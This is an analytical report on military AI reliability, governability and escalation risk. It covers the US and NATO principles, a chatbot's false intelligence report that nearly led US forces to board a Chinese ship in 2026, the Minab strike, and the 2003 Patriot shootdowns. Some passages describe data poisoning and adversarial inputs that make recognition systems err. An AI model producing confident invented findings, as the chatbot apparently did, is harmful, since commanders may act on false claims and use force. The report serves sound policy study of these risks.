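# Reliable and manipulation-resistant military AI as a safeguard against accidental escalation

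## What the principles require and how a technical failure can escalate a conflict

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, analyse intelligence, suggest courses of action and steer weapons. Such software makes mistakes, and between two hostile states a mistake can start fighting that neither government wanted. The United States in 2020 and NATO in 2021 adopted principles that require military AI to be reliable and governable. Reliable means roughly that it works as intended in the uses its makers tested it for. Governable means that people can notice when it behaves in unintended ways and switch it off. Neither set of principles mentions escalation, so whether following them would make a crisis less likely to grow by mistake is a separate question. Answering it requires care with terms, because "reliable" and "accidental" each cover several things, and in practice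 one can be present without the others.

### What military AI does today

The US Defense Department started Maven, its flagship AI project, in 2017. The software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps military commands point analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI in all. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines intelligence from many sources and supports command and control. Its use across the US military surged in 2026, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

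The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses information or suggests options but leaves the decision to a person. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) write in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders want such software especially at the operational level of war, where they must combine a great deal of information quickly before making life-and-death decisions. An autonomous weapon system, which a separate Pentagon directive covers, is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it can fire on the bus, whereas a decision-support system can only pass the mistake on to an officer, who may catch it. Officers do not always catch such errors, because people who work with machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept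 a machine's output without adequate checking.

American planning is moving towards more autonomy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the development of AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The order is part of the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. In April the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to the Russian portal Mail.ru (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, the new version describes systems in which AI may start an action while a human monitors it, where earlier doctrine had the human start it, and warns against relying on AI output without human control. The Pentagon told Bloomberg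 that its AI does not select and strike targets automatically (72news.ru, 2026, relaying the same report). Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes under one headquarters. Its planners aim for a first operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

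The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) cites the war in Ukraine as a sign that the military use of AI is growing, but finds its adoption uneven across NATO's European members. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (July 2026) says the alliance is "adopting powerful AI models".

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A step that one government considers routine therefore counts as escalation if the other considers it serious. The three kinds of escalation differ in what the people in authority intended.

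Suppose two hostile states, Arland and Belmark, share a river border. One night a missile from an Arland drone destroys a Belmark guard post and kills four soldiers. By morning Belmark's artillery is firing across the river.

In one version of the story, nobody in Arland ordered the strike. The drone's recognition software mistook a radio mast on the post for a rocket launcher, and the drone fired. This is accidental escalation, which starts from an event that no one in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken launch. The strike was also an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

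In a variant of this case, the drone could not fire by itself. An Arland colonel read the software's report of a rocket launcher, believed it and ordered the strike. He expected Belmark to accept the loss of a weapon that had seemed about to fire. Belmark's government knew that it had no launcher there and concluded that an invasion had begun. This is inadvertent escalation, which results from a deliberate act by people who did not expect it to escalate the conflict, often because they misread the situation. The strike was again an unintended engagement, because the colonel meant to hit a launcher and hit a guard post instead. The term concerns the target, regardless of how the shot came about.

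Arland's cabinet might instead have known exactly what stood on the river bank and ordered the strike expecting Belmark to retaliate, because it judged that a war now would go better than a war next year. This would be deliberate escalation, a step that leaders take knowing it will intensify the conflict.

Belmark's soldiers see the same missile in all three versions, and their government has to guess the intent behind it within hours. Better engineering in Arland could prevent the first strike and perhaps the second, but it would not help Belmark tell either of them from the third.

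### Reliability, robustness, manipulation and control

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its designers intend in the uses they designed and tested it for. Testers usually express it as an error rate. A recognition program that correctly labels 990 of 1,000 test images of vehicles has an error rate of 1 per cent for images like those.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs differ from those used to build and test it. Engineers call a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use a distribution shift. For example, a program tested only on images of vehicles in desert sun may mislabel the same vehicles under snow, or a make of civilian truck that its training images never included. A system can therefore be reliable in testing and still be fragile in the field.

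Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system err by altering its inputs, its training data or the text it reads. Robustness to weather gives little protection against it, because an opponent searches for the system's weak points. Even if engineers added thousands of pictures of snow, fog and dust to the training data, an opponent might still find a paint pattern that makes the system label a tank as a bus.

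Reliability corresponds to the average error over the cases that testers expect, and robustness to the average error over cases that differ from those. Resistance to manipulation depends on the worst error that an opponent can cause with the means available, which can be very bad even when the average error is low. For example, a program that fails on one input in a million will do very well in tests, but an opponent who finds that input can make the program fail every time by presenting it repeatedly.

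Manipulation can also begin before the system exists. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a policy roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes data poisoning, in which an adversary slips bad data into the material a model learns from. Poisoning could make AI even more brittle in new environments. The US intelligence community's research agency has run two programmes on the problem: TrojAI, which looks for signs that a model learned from poisoned data, and SAILS, which tries to keep attackers from discovering sensitive training data. No general solution exists. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, warns in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* that existing methods of making AI more robust tend to reduce performance, and that fixing one weakness may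 worsen another.

Governability is the ability to notice that a system is behaving in unintended ways and to disengage or deactivate it. Noticing is usually harder than deactivating, because an operator who receives a steady run of plausible but false reports has no reason to turn the system off. Even when the fault is obvious, there may be little time to act, as with a missile that needs only forty seconds to reach its target. Turning off a decision-support system also does not correct the beliefs of a general who has already read its false report.

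### The American and NATO wording

The US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, set out in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020): responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "reliable" principle requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses". Their "safety, security, and effectiveness" must undergo "testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life-cycles". The "governable" principle requires the department to build AI that fulfils its intended functions and has "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". People must also be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

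The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the principles in 2019, had asked for tests of "safety, security, and robustness", but the department replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" and did not explain the change in its announcement. The change may matter little, because the Board's version also limited testing to a system's defined domain of use. Under either version, a system can pass every required test and then, in a crisis, receive an input that the tests never covered.

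NATO's 2021 AI strategy also includes reliability among its six principles, alongside lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability there covers the "safety, security, and robustness" of AI within "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing and assurance that include NATO or national certification. Under the same principle, the allies commit to protecting their AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", which the American wording covers only with the word "security". NATO's governability principle requires detection and deactivation in much the same terms as the American one and adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". Neither text sets a maximum error rate or a minimum range of test conditions.

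Both texts depend on a system having a defined use, which suits a program that recognises tanks better than a large language model, which can draft a plan or answer a question on almost any subject. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues that the government should accredit such models for one specific use at a time and never give them blanket approval. That would keep the reliability principle meaningful, but it would also require separate testing for each of the many tasks staff officers might give a single model.

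### Whether the principles still stand in late 2026

Both sets of principles formally remain in force, but the American set has come under more pressure over the past year. In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which is hard to reconcile with testing across a system's whole life. The strategy neither names nor revokes the 2020 principles, and *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026) notes that it does not mention the ethical use of AI. Hegseth also directed the department's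 AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so the principles may well be rewritten.

None had appeared by the autumn. In October GAO still described the department's "Responsible AI" approach as the means of carrying out the 2020 principles. In November the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" where they had said "artificial intelligence". Vincent points out that the new vocabulary changes no existing regulation. The Marine Corps told its personnel that the rules on responsible use stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). An Air Force command that published its own AI strategy the same month directed its staff to follow the department's 2021 responsible-AI guidance, ExecutiveGov reports in *AFMC Issues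 Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. That guidance, a Department of Defense memorandum, repeats the "reliable" and "governable" principles almost word for word.

In April 2026, the department had still not finished 29 of the 64 tasks it had set itself to put responsible AI into practice, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. The council where the department's branches discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

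GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, as KJZZ reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Governability depends on monitoring, since operators must notice a fault before they can switch the system off because of it. The ten projects were a small sample of several hundred, and some were at an early stage, so the survey shows that a problem exists but not how large it is. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets rest on a memo, which has less force than a department instruction.

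NATO's principles have changed less. The alliance's revised 2024 strategy restated all six and called for a shared system of testing and validation, and NATO does not appear to have replaced that strategy since. A separate NATO document applies the six principles to autonomous systems that rely on AI.

### Three routes from an AI failure to escalation

CSET pairs each kind of escalation with a way in which AI can fail.

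Accidental escalation can follow when a state mounts an offensive operation that uses AI, or that interferes with an opponent's AI, and causes failures that nobody foresaw. Imagine that Arland's hackers disrupt the software of one Belmark radar to hide a single reconnaissance flight. The same software runs Belmark's missile-warning network, so the whole network shuts down, and Belmark's air force prepares for an attack.

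Leaders misled by bad information can escalate a conflict inadvertently. An AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the problem gives them false information, as when the recognition software wrongly reported a rocket launcher to the colonel. CSET advises commanders to use AI only for narrow questions that suit it and to leave an adversary's intent for humans to interpret.

In the case of deliberate escalation, Arland's engineers find that somebody has tampered with the country's air defence software, but they cannot tell how far the tampering extends. If war already looks close, Arland's leaders may prefer to strike while they believe their forces still work.

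CSET derives these routes from reasoning about how technical faults would combine with the pressures of a crisis, not from past events. The pairings are also looser than the scheme suggests, since bad information could equally persuade a cabinet to choose war on purpose. The underlying dilemma still seems sound. Leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield, but relying on it creates a new uncertainty about when the AI will fail. CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, instead lists five pathways by which military AI could undermine stability between the United States and China. CSET's scheme is a closer fit for a question about failures, because the CNAS scheme covers military AI in general, including applications that work as designed.

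### The chain from input to response

Anyone who expects reliable and manipulation-resistant AI to guard against escalation by mistake is making a claim about a chain of events:

1. The system meets an input that its makers did not foresee, or an opponent deceives it.
2. The system errs.
3. The error passes the human checks.
4. Armed forces use force or prepare to use it.
5. The other side reads the act as intended.
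6. The other side responds.

The "reliable" principle mainly addresses the second link. Testing reveals errors while engineers can still correct them, but only for the kinds of input the tests include. The principle also helps with the first link, because a commander who keeps a program to its defined use exposes it to fewer strange inputs, and good security leaves an opponent fewer openings. It cannot stop an opponent from trying to interfere with the program. CSET proposes that states commit to restraint in operations against each other's AI where the risk of escalation is high, which would require an agreement between governments.

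The "governable" principle addresses the third and fourth links. Signs of odd behaviour give officers a reason to doubt a report, and a working off switch can keep an error from leading to the use of force if somebody uses it in time. NATO's clause on human-machine interaction and the American "traceable" principle, which requires the relevant personnel to understand the technology, also help at the third link. Once an autonomous weapon is active, there may be nobody at that link to stop an error from leading to the use of force. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments, the erosion of human oversight and unanticipated escalation as separate risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Making these weapons more reliable would not necessarily improve human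 oversight.

The conflict escalates only if every link in the chain holds, so the probability of escalation is the product of the probabilities of the links, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore cuts the danger tenfold if nothing else changes. For example, if a program gives one false alarm in every 1,000 reports and officers miss one false alarm in ten, one report in 10,000 misleads a commander. Engineers might then reduce false alarms to one in 10,000 reports, but officers who hardly ever see the program fail might check less and miss half of those that remain. One report in 20,000 would then mislead a commander, half the original rate. If the armed forces also trusted the program enough to use it ten times as often, commanders would receive five times as many false alarms as they did at the start.

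The discovery of a compromise can escalate a conflict without every step in the chain taking place. News of the tampering in Arland's air defences is enough to frighten the cabinet, even if the tampering has not yet caused an error. Governability could add to the pressure, because better monitoring makes tampering more likely to be discovered, and an order to switch off the suspect system causes the loss that the leaders fear. A backup that does not share the suspect software would reduce the pressure on them, but neither the American nor the NATO wording requires one.

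The fifth and sixth links in the chain depend on Belmark's government, and the principles do not address them. Belmark cannot inspect Arland's test records during a crisis, and it may mistake a true account of a malfunction for an excuse. Confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between states such as notification or a hotline, are meant to reduce this kind of misperception. Governability could make them somewhat more effective. If Arland calls within minutes to say that a drone fired by mistake, Belmark has more reason to believe it when the rest of Arland's drones turn round and land.

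## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The chatbot served as a decision-support system, and no autonomous weapon was involved. The officers who planned the boarding apparently did not know they were relying on such a system.

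### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had some intelligence on the ship's manifest (the list of its cargo), and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

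The report circulated across the US military, and commanders treated it as accurate. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine account of the CNN story, they checked the claim against the original data and called off the operation before anyone boarded. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its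 commercial voyage.

The error therefore got through four of the six links in the chain from input to response. A system made an error, the error got past the first human checks, and armed forces prepared to act on it. In the fifth and sixth links, the other side interprets the act and responds. The error didn't reach those links because US officers stopped before a boarding took place.

### What is not known

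Every detailed account of the episode goes back to CNN's four unnamed sources, so the articles that repeat the story do not confirm it independently. The details that show how close the boarding came, the armed party and the aircraft, come from two people each. The retellings also differ in small ways. Israel National News attributes the two most quoted remarks, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", to one person, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two.

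CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented its finding or misread an ambiguous item on the manifest. The ship's name and the date are not public either.

CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the likelihood of such an error may not depend much on which it was. The distinction matters more for explaining how the classified material reached the chatbot. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave it a mix of open and classified information, while other retellings say the chatbot combined the two itself. If the analyst chose the material, they could have checked each piece. If the chatbot retrieved the material from government files, it was probably a government system,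 and the analyst may never have seen everything behind the answer.

The most important gap in the public accounts is what prompted the closer look. It may have been a routine check before any boarding, which would mean the military's safeguards worked, although late. But if one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence. The official declined to discuss specific reports or alleged operational plans, neither confirming nor denying the story. On the same day, President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House over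 what he called fake news, without saying whether this story was a reason. No inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing and failures inside a US department, appears to have published a finding on the episode by late October.

### Why a boarding would have been inadvertent escalation

If the operation had gone ahead, officers would have deliberately ordered the boarding of the ship they had in mind, so it would not have been accidental escalation. The order would have rested on a false belief, much like the Arland colonel's strike on a rocket launcher that did not exist.

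The false belief would also have led the officers to misjudge how China would react. A government caught shipping nuclear weapons components to a war zone has reasons to keep quiet, or at least to limit its protest. If the cargo was innocent, China would have seen armed Americans seize a merchant ship on an invented charge, and would have had strong reason to respond publicly. Officers who expected China to say little could have read a strong response as aggression.

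This classification assumes that the planners did not expect a serious clash, but nobody has published what they expected. If they foresaw an armed Chinese response and accepted the risk, the boarding would have been deliberate escalation based on a false premise.

It is also uncertain how far the conflict would have grown. A boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, according to The Maritime Executive, but Perfil points out that the public evidence cannot show whether fighting would have followed. A diplomatic incident is easier to defend as a prediction than a war, which would have required China to respond with force, and nothing public suggests that Chinese forces were near enough to do so. But escalation requires only that one side regard the step as significant, and an armed boarding would very likely have met that standard even if no one had fired.

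When the story broke, China's government had not commented or said whether it knew of the American plans. Two days later, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reported reactions from Chinese analysts. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for mechanisms to keep technological failures from turning into security crises, and said the two countries could set them up without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. If the ship had been boarded by mistake, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that a chatbot was to blame, and such a mechanism might have helped.

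### How a standard format hid the error

Readers of intelligence cannot check every statement, so they partly judge a report by its form. They take the usual layout as a sign that an analyst has gathered sources, weighed them and chosen the wording with care. This was reasonable when writing such a report took a trained person hours, but a chatbot can now produce the same layout in seconds, whether or not anyone has done the analysis.

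The second use of AI made a chatbot's answer look like finished work. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. If the analyst had forwarded the original exchange instead, the recipients would have had at least two reasons to doubt the answer, because they would have seen that it came from a chatbot and that there was no second opinion.

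Formatting can also hide the difference between a fact and an inference. Suppose, for example, that a manifest lists vacuum pumps and an intercepted call mentions a buyer in Iran. Both facts may be correct, but food packers and uranium enrichment plants both use vacuum pumps, so inferring a weapons programme is a guess. An experienced analyst would mark it as one, perhaps with a stated level of confidence. If a chatbot writes the guess in the same tone as the facts, and a second pass through AI polishes all three into one paragraph, the reader cannot tell the guess from the evidence. The secret material makes the problem worse, because a true intercept makes the conclusion beside it seem more credible.

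The analyst may have shown automation bias. The commanders, however, trusted a report they thought was a colleague's work, so training them to be sceptical of AI would have helped little unless they knew they were reading AI output.

### Which requirement would have caught the error

Limits on intended use, which the American "reliable" principle requires, could have prevented the error. An approval that covered formatting but not the identification of cargo would have ruled out the analyst's first query. Nobody has said publicly whether any such limit applied. The department's January 2026 strategy called for giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at all classification levels. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon promotes its own platform, GenAI.mil, for deep research as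 well as for formatting documents. The analyst did roughly those two things, although it is unclear whether GenAI.mil was the tool used. A limit also works only if people observe it, and some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI puts analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster.

Source tracing would have linked each claim in the report to its source documents. A reader who followed the link for the nuclear claim would have found a manifest and some intercepts, none of which established it. Officials eventually did much the same check by examining the original data, but tracing would have let the first recipient do it in minutes. Tracing works only if someone follows the links and they lead to real documents, since a chatbot can invent a reference as easily as a finding. The American "traceable" principle does not require such links.

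Labelling the report as AI-assisted would have given commanders a reason for doubt from the beginning, but it would not have shown them which sentence to doubt. The analyst used AI both to reach the conclusion and to lay out the page, and a general label would not distinguish between these uses, although only the first put a false claim into the report. If AI soon helps with most reports, nearly all of them will carry the label and readers will learn to ignore it. A more useful label would identify which judgements came from a model and whether a person had checked them against the sources.

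Independent confirmation before the use of force would probably have been the most dependable safeguard, because it works even if nobody knows that AI was involved. Officers would have had to confirm what the ship was carrying from a source other than the chatbot, such as records from the port where it had loaded. The same check would catch a human analyst's mistake or a forged document. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly called in Global Times for keeping the traditional discipline of checking information against several sources.

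The value of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If a chatbot wrongly reports weapons components in one query out of 100, and an unrelated check wrongly confirms one in 20 of those false reports, both fail in one query out of 2,000. If a second analyst asks the same chatbot the same question, or relies on the report already circulating, the combined error rate may stay close to one in 100. This is more likely when a report is widely distributed, because other offices repeat its claim and the repetitions look like confirmation.

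Confirming a report takes time, and a ship carrying real weapons components might reach port while officers wait. But a merchant ship is slow, and in this case there was time for a check that stopped the operation. Crews facing an incoming missile may not have time for one. Neither the American nor the NATO principles require independent confirmation before force is used.

An off switch, the core of governability, would hardly have helped. The chatbot showed no obvious fault that would have led anyone to turn it off, and turning it off after the report had gone out would not have recalled the report.

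### The senators' letter

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had written to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to demand investigations. All three are senior Democrats with oversight roles, Warner on the intelligence committee, Reed on armed services and Coons on defence spending. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* reported that they asked the two officials to give inspectors general unrestricted access. The senators also want the findings made public as far as possible, and want to know whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting have stayed hidden. One of CNN's sources gave some basis for that question, saying that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

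The senators' letter gives two examples, the aborted operation against the ship and an American strike on Minab in Iran, and relies on public reports for both. The senators call the false finding about the ship a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a confident but invented answer. Their letter therefore adds political weight to CNN's account but no new evidence.

They complain more broadly that the administration has put the speed of adoption ahead of governance. They object to its revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security, and to a Pentagon strategy that in their view treats governance requirements as obstacles. They also accuse the department of harassing an American AI company that resisted the use of its products in fully autonomous lethal operations. The letter does not name the company, but the description fits Anthropic. In March,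 Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over such uses. The same month, Warner and five colleagues asked six AI companies what rules govern the department's use of their models.

The senators argue that professional standards should keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report that agencies distribute, especially reports that may lead to force against a nuclear-armed adversary. No procedure can keep out every error. Giving priority to those reports is more practical, because it would concentrate the strictest checks on the few that could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

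### Stale data and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Walls had separated the school from the compound since about 2017. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

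Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed humans. Bloomberg later reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and a shortened timetable in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

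Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believes a human made the final decision, and the inquiry was still unpublished. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

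These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Software may have proposed a site that the database wrongly listed as military, and people may then have approved it without checking recent images. If so, Maven could have processed every record as designed and still passed on the error. A more reliable program would then not have saved the school, but linking the 2019 note to the targeting database might have. The strike was an unintended engagement in a war that had already begun, so it is weaker evidence about how wars start than the ship episode.

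### The gap in weapons policy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only informs a human decision. An analyst's chatbot therefore falls outside it, and so does Maven when people choose the targets. Yet in the ship episode, a chatbot's answer nearly led armed forces to board another nuclear power's ship. The argument for closing this gap is that software can lead to the use of force by influencing people's decisions as well as by firing a weapon, but only weapons must pass the directive's reviews.

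Decision-support systems are also subject to rules, but weaker and more scattered ones. The department's responsible-AI tenets apply to them only through a memo. KJZZ reports that six of the ten project officials in GAO's survey said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and that the projects included tools for processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the output. One of them said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

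Extending the weapons rules to decision-support systems faces serious objections. These systems leave a person in charge, and that person must already follow the rules on intelligence and targeting. Officials also could not review every question that three million people ask a chatbot the way they would review a new missile. The disagreement is about whether the person in charge is an effective check. In the ship episode, people caught the error, but only after several others had accepted it and aircraft had taken off.

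A narrower rule could govern decisions to use force rather than the software itself. Before any use of force against another state, an officer would have to certify that no essential claim rested on AI output alone, and name the separate evidence for each claim. The rule would not restrict routine uses of chatbots. It would have required someone to establish what the Chinese ship was carrying before the aircraft took off.

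## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its crew can launch interceptor missiles at the ones that appear to be threats. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, much less time than the officers who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, who were able to go back to the original data.

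### How a Patriot crew mistook a Tornado for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's investigation. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight towards the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge, got no reply and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

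Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent to the base. The RAF investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The electronic challenge is part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. A power failure had most likely disabled the Tornado's IFF equipment. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started,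 but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. Some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know about the fault and had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The investigators concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, but said only that the missing Mode 1 codes made it more likely. If the power failure disabled both modes, loading those codes would not have helped.

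The battery was "operating autonomously", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was choosing the targets. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The procedures for returning aircraft also did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

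The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had focused on generic threats, with little attention to recognising false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar and be killed, so firing was a reasonable decision given the crew's training and display.

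The American and British accounts emphasise different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account explains better why one faulty part was enough to kill two people. Patriot itself needed changes, because equipment often breaks in war and a system that treats a missing IFF reply as a sign of attack endangers every friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter.

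### How three posts confirmed the same error

The F/A-18 case shows that contact with other units does not always correct an error. On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. One Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence command centre, which also designated the aircraft's track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending.

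Each report made the others seem more credible. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The agreement between the two batteries and the centre was weaker evidence than it seemed. The batteries used the same type of radar and software, and the centre had already heard from the first battery when it classified the track. Calling the carrier to ask where its aircraft were would have been a more independent check.

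The summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to the error. Without a public explanation of the error, outsiders cannot tell whether better software, better training or both would have prevented it.

### Fixed rules on an unexpected battlefield

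Patriot's classification used criteria that people had written into the computer. It did not use machine learning, in which software derives its own criteria from examples. The case is still relevant to AI because the computer applied its criteria correctly but in conditions they did not suit.

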